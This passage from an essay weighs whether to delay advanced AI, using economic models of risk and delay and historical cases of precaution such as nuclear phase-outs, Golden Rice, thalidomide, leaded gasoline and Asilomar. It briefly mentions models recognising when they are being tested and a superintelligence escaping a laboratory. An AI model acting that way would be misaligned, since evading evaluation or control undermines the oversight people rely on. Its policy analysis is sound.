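Longer lives change the result, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Someone with the sharper curvature, offered a single gamble with everybody's life, should accept a risk of at most 14 percent in exchange for unlimited wealth, because it would make each year only a sixth better than it is now. The same person should accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double the years they have left at their present standard of living. Jones likewise finds that the risk worth running rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. The benefits-first case is therefore much stronger if it rests on medicine rather than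 growth.

In Jones's simple model, the danger per year never falls, so a pause has no purpose. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added to the model growth from sources other than AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. With the code corrected, some pauses are worthwhile in the extended model.

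Besides delaying AI, society could spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk from COVID-19 of roughly 0.3 percent. These figures are estimates of what removing the risk would be worth. Researchers may not be able to spend that much usefully, and money cannot remove a danger that nobody knows how to fix. But if money can speed up safety research, it raises *d* for a given delay, or achieves the same cut in risk with a shorter one.

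### Waiting to find out

Nobody has to choose the length of a delay in advance. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Waiting has this value only if they learn something that could change their decision and can still make it afterwards.

Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden fault that would lead to catastrophe. If a year of testing would let engineers find and repair half of such faults, the risk would fall to 5 percent. That reduction is seven times what would be needed to offset a year's delay if the system's benefits are enormous. If the tests would expose only one fault in 15, waiting would roughly break even. If the company would launch whatever the tests showed, the delay would not reduce the risk, and people the system could have saved would die during the year.

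Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a version of this in which developers don't know how dangerous their system is and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The tests are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they still help because developers can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after repeated failures. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge let the results affect the decision. OpenAI did so when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests. Tests are also less informative if models can tell that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could.

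In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the idea to a whole economy. They model a new technology that industries can adopt at different times, while society gradually learns how much harm it might do. In their model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Early caution limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful, and society can relax that caution as the evidence improves.

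Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A better technology has larger benefits, but it can also do more harm to an economy that already depends on it, so learning about the danger first becomes more valuable. This contradicts the common assumption that waiting becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more impressive.

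In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because other people bear some of the harm. A single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favored a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. Such a policy suits dangers that appear on a small scale first, such as bad medical software, but offers less protection against a superintelligence that could escape from a single laboratory.

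Waiting normally preserves the option to launch later, whereas launching a system that escapes control can't be undone. This is the best argument for some delay under uncertainty, and unlike the precautionary principle, it doesn't require anyone to prove that AI is safe. But a pause can also become permanent. If a one-year pause has a 1 percent chance of never ending, the reduction in risk needed to justify it rises from 0.7 to about 1.6 percentage points in the case of enormous benefits. In one scenario Bostrom describes, a pause never ends because the people in power are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they grow old, others like them have taken over.

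### When delay buys nothing, or makes things worse

If companies stop training new models and their safety researchers have nothing useful to study, *d* is close to zero. Bostrom warns that people who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one that would have helped. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork.

Delay can increase the danger if a less careful developer carries on. Suppose a careful company is certain to finish first if it doesn't wait, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and waiting a year would lower that chance to 9 percent. Its rival's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing one. If waiting gives the rival a 9 percent chance of finishing first, that cancels the benefit of the careful company's extra work. If the delay must also make up for the deaths that occur during the year, even a chance of about 3 percent is too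 high. Andreessen and Lowry's warnings about China amount to claims that *d* is zero or negative for a country that stops alone.

Bostrom considers a pause by a company with a secure lead relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are at most months apart. A joint halt could last longer, though strict worldwide enforcement would make a permanent ban more likely.

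A pause can also make AI capabilities jump suddenly when it ends. If governments stop companies from training larger models while chips and methods keep improving, companies can use all of those improvements at once when training resumes. Suppose the improvements together double the effective computing power that a given training budget buys each year. After a three-year pause, the first new model could be trained with eight times as much effective computing power as the last one, and nobody would have had experience with the models in between. A pause that also covered chip production and research on methods would reduce this problem, but it would be much harder to enforce.

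*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes why Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks sudden progress is dangerous. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI suddenly begins to improve itself, the first company to reach that point could gain a lead equivalent to many years, so each company has more reason to race. Gradual progress also lets people see the danger in existing systems without extrapolating. Ord thinks this could make an agreement between the United States and China more plausible than it looks today. His argument supports slowing the sudden stage itself, and it counts against a pause that would be followed by a burst of progress.

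### Where the three views part

Supporters of caution put *p* at 10 percent or far higher, and many of them count future generations. On those assumptions even a small *d* justifies a year's delay, so their case is hard to defeat unless delay achieves nothing or backfires. Their case is weakest on whether delay would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to have a workable fix in time, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If researchers don't know what they would do with an extra year, they can't be confident it would help much.

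People who put the benefits first disagree about the size of the risk. Andreessen thinks AI cannot want anything, which makes *p* practically zero. If *p* is below the annual death rate, a year of safety research cannot prevent as many deaths as the delay would allow. Someone who accepts a risk of several percent has to show instead that delay would reduce the risk too little, or that rivals would make the delay useless. Amodei accepts both the danger and the promise of enormous benefits, and has called for a slowdown. His position is consistent if he expects the extra time to cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year.

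Critics who care most about present harms doubt that superintelligence is coming, so they expect neither the catastrophe nor the centuries of life. They would also count what AI does to people now. A year's delay is worthwhile even when *d* is zero if the harm it prevents, from faulty policing software, deepfakes and the like, outweighs the benefits it postpones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be useful but slow to spread, so in their view a year's delay in developing it would postpone the benefits by less than a year.

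People in this debate often state their estimates of *p* but almost never their estimates of *d*. Yet someone who believes the risk is 10 percent could reasonably support a pause that lowers it to 8 percent and oppose one that lowers it to 9.9 percent. Researchers could at least measure related quantities, such as how many planted faults an independent team catches before and after a year of work on its testing methods. A large improvement would be evidence that more time improves safety, though only for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant.

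## What earlier technologies show about needless and neglected warnings

With earlier technologies, governments have both acted on needless warnings and neglected sound ones, and researchers have tried to count the deaths that followed. Counting the deaths a precaution caused requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and most of the disputes are about that estimate.

### Nuclear power

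Opponents of delay often cite nuclear power as a technology that fear held back. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that countries without reactors would have burned fossil fuels instead, about 95 percent of it coal. They multiplied the electricity generated by the deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. The European figures were about 29 deaths for coal, 3 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power.

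The coal figure could be four times too high or too low, so the total could be anything from about half a million to 7 million. Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"*, objected that renewables and energy efficiency displace emissions better than reactors do. In their *Response to Comment*, Kharecha and Hansen answered that only plants able to run around the clock can readily replace coal. They seem to be right for the years they studied, since wind and solar supplied very little electricity then. Kharecha and Hansen left out deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons because nobody could estimate them meaningfully. That was reasonable, but it means the study compares everyday deaths and omits the worst harm nuclear technology could cause.

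The figure of 1.84 million deaths also measures the good done by reactors that countries built, not the harm done by caution. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better test of that harm. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data and machine learning to predict what each power plant would have produced if the ten reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

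Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) estimates that the extra pollution from the phase-out killed about 1,100 people a year. Valued at $7.9 million per life, those deaths made up $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of about $12 billion. The benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was less than $200 million. Jarvis and colleagues' 2022 version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still far more than the benefit. At 1,100 pollution deaths a year, the closures would have saved lives overall only if the reactors had, for example, more than an 11 percent chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people.

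Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to say that the phase-out drove Germany to coal, because coal-fired generation fell from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 241 in 2018. But it could have fallen further, since new wind and solar power replaced reactors when it could have replaced coal, as Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains. Ramana and Delumeau argue more convincingly that renewables grew because of the original phase-out law of 2002. If Germans built wind farms because the reactors were closing, Germany would have had fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the results hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

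Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2021), Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that people used less power as a result, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, and concluded that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

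The evidence on hot weather conflicts. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different power-saving targets and found that the government's campaigns raised deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 deaths a year. But *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) found that heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 percent in the areas that cut electricity use most. The earthquake had also knocked out several power stations, so Japan would have been short of electricity that summer even if it had kept every undamaged reactor running.

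### Golden Rice

In 2000, researchers announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within 12 months of losing their sight.

India never approved Golden Rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) found that, even allowing for the option value of waiting, the delay made sense only if the government believed approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. The dollar figure reflects how much weight officials must have given to fear of the rice, not any harm it would have done.

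The estimate assumes that a useful crop was ready for approval. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* states that the rice was ready except for regulatory approval, but this is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and it took researchers until 2005 to produce one with up to 23 times as much. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that its test lines yielded less than ordinary rice. Indian breeders who crossed the trait into a popular local variety got stunted plants with pale leaves, because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene the rice needed.

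Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, argued in 2016 that such problems explain the delay better than activism does. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blames the opposition almost entirely, according to Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity*. Protesters did tear up a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to their critics and stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of years of healthy life.

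The two explanations overlap, because breeders who can't easily run field trials take longer to discover that their plants are stunted. Still, nobody had a productive Indian variety in 2002, so the figure of 1.4 million years is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024.

### Medicines since thalidomide

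Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety.

In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Econlib points out that the problem with thalidomide was safety, which the FDA already checked. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* cites experts who think the FDA would probably have approved the drug even under the new law. But the law also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time, a deadline Kelsey had been fighting for more than a year.

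The number of new chemical compounds that drug companies introduced fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16 a year in 1963 to 1970, according to figures from the economist Sam Peltzman reproduced in Stanford University course material. In 1973 Peltzman compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their medicines.

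Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) describes the hostile reception Peltzman got in Congress, though the FDA soon began to admit that a "drug lag" existed. The slowdown in drug discovery outside the United States was a harder problem for him. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. Regulation therefore seems to explain a good part of the American decline, but not all. Thalidomide itself had probably made companies everywhere more careful.

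The heart drug practolol illustrates both mistakes. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors, who were already prescribing it, then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs turned out to protect the heart without causing this damage. The FDA was right not to approve practolol, even though Wardell was also right that Americans were dying for lack of a drug like it.

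Drug approval depends on what the drug is for. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman quotes an FDA lawyer who said that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. In 2006 the FDA approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it.

### Asbestos, lead and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published the best-known collection of neglected warnings, *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the first volume (2001), it asked experts to find out when people first warned of each hazard, how others responded, and what it cost.

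| | Early warning | Decisive restriction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos** | 1898, by a British factory inspector | 1999, when Britain banned the last type in use | 101 years |
| **Leaded gasoline** | 1925, by scientists advising the U.S. Surgeon General | 1996, when the United States banned it for cars | 71 years |
| **Ozone-destroying chemicals** | 1974, by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

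Asbestos fibers can cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, decades after someone inhales them. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link was plausible but unproven, rather than in 1993 would have prevented some 34,000 deaths and saved €19 billion. Like the estimates for nuclear power, this one depends on what would have been used instead. It assumes that builders could have found safe substitutes in 1965 and that few people would have died in fires that asbestos would have stopped.

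After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, the manufacturer of leaded gasoline suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee had about seven months, far too little time to detect slow poisoning, and studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. They had to infer many people's childhood exposure, and poverty may account for part of the link between lead and IQ, but few scientists doubt that the damage was large.

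Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The treaty let its members tighten the limits as evidence came in, and they did so repeatedly. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without such controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The treaty is the most encouraging precedent for a global agreement on AI, although a few companies made most of the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell.

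### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume contained no false alarms because its editors looked for some but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They suggested the Y2K computer bug for later study. That case shows why false alarms are hard to identify. Companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting dates in software, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. We would expect that result whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. The best clue is that countries that spent much less also had few problems.

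For the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They agreed about only four: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a corn disease in the early 1970s. In most of the others, they judged that the risk was real, that scientists were still undecided, or that no government had regulated at all. The swine flu case shows that even a short precaution can do harm. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralyzing nerve disorder.

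Hansen and Tickner's review started with alarms that had been called false, so it showed mainly that people who complain of false alarms often choose bad examples. It can't support the summary in BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, which said that scientists' early alarms are rarely false. Measuring how often alarms are false would require starting with a list of alarms and checking how each turned out.

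Their definition also leaves out a common way that caution can cause deaths, which is by replacing a real hazard with a worse one. Germany's reactors could have melted down, so closing them was not a false alarm under this definition, even if smoke from the coal burned in their place did more harm. The agency says on its web page for the second volume that the project illustrates how damaging neglect of the precautionary principle can be, and it acknowledges in the volume's introduction that most of the cases are missed alarms. The collection therefore has the opposite bias to Pessimists Archive, the collection of failed warnings that Andreessen uses.

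### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

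About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the California conference center where Eric Horvitz's AI panel gathered 34 years later. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory for riskier experiments, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, after tests suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In one test, researchers put a virus's DNA into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected.

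The danger seems to have been small, so this may have been another false alarm, but the pause lasted only seven months and probably delayed medicine very little. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. Researchers could name the experiments that worried them, test the danger on a small scale and loosen the rules as results came in. The leaded gasoline committee also had about seven months, but it was studying a poison that takes years to show its effects.

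The companies that train the most advanced AI models would find it harder to copy Asilomar. Berg was asking academics to give up a few experiments, whereas these companies would be giving up their main product. The NIH could also later withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but an agreement among well-meaning researchers did nothing to stop the Soviet government from secretly building a weapons program that would use the new methods.

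### Films and photographs

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened on March 16, 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities had already nearly stopped ordering reactors several years earlier, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt, who wrote *Freakonomics*, suggested in 2007 that the film's effect on public anxiety had helped to end the growth of American nuclear power, but the film opened too close to the accident for anyone to separate their effects. The film also can't explain much about Germany, where protests against reactors had begun earlier in the 1970s.

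Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the New York Times. The word seems to have had little effect for several years. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato paste made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labeled and often outsold the ordinary kind. Sales fell only after a scientist claimed on television in 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and British newspapers took up "Frankenstein food" as a slogan the following winter. The name may have amplified that scare, but it was already in use during the two years when shoppers were buying the paste. Nobody has shown that the name affected India's decision on Golden Rice.

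The evidence that Frankenstein influenced policy is stronger in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard planned a laboratory for gene-splicing in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster", and asked whether this was the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream. The city council halted the riskier experiments for about seven months, until a board of local residents recommended allowing them with extra safeguards. But prominent Harvard biologists also opposed the laboratory, and the council might well have acted on their advice.

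Pictures of real victims and accidents have more clearly influenced policy. The 1962 drug bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke, and then it passed unanimously. Econlib credits the photographs of newborns in Europe. Angela Merkel's government had just extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors when the Fukushima footage arrived, and it reversed that decision within months. Both decisions would very likely have been different without the events in the pictures, but the pictures did not show officials what remedy would help in either case.

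### How far the comparison with AI goes

Either side of this argument can choose a case that supports it, such as nuclear power, where caution led to deaths, or asbestos, where neglected warnings did. A fair estimate of how often each mistake happens would require a complete list of past warnings, including forgotten ones about products that were dropped or turned out to be harmless, and nobody has compiled one.

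In all these cases, people could see the damage and stop it while most of humanity was unharmed. Doctors could count tumors and measure lead in blood, although stopping the harm sometimes took a century and came too late for the victims. Many of the harms AI does now can also be seen and stopped, as could the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company detected and repaired. For such harms, these cases support acting early on modest evidence, keeping the research independent of the companies that profit, and revising the rules often. Given the estimates for Germany and Japan, regulators should also ask what people will use in place of a restricted technology.

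The record is much less informative about extinction. Humanity has survived every earlier technology, but anyone looking back would find that it had, whatever the risks were. This survival is therefore weak evidence that the next technology is safe. Superintelligence, unlike earlier technologies, would also be able to plan.

The closest thing to a precedent is the fear that an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, which physicists ruled out. Some of the scientists working on the bomb raised the possibility in 1942. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not happen, and a 1946 Los Alamos report found that the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, even under pessimistic assumptions. They could settle the question on paper because they understood the physics of burning nitrogen fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable equations for the goals a model will learn in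 training. Even good equations can leave something out. In 1954 American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and their hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted.
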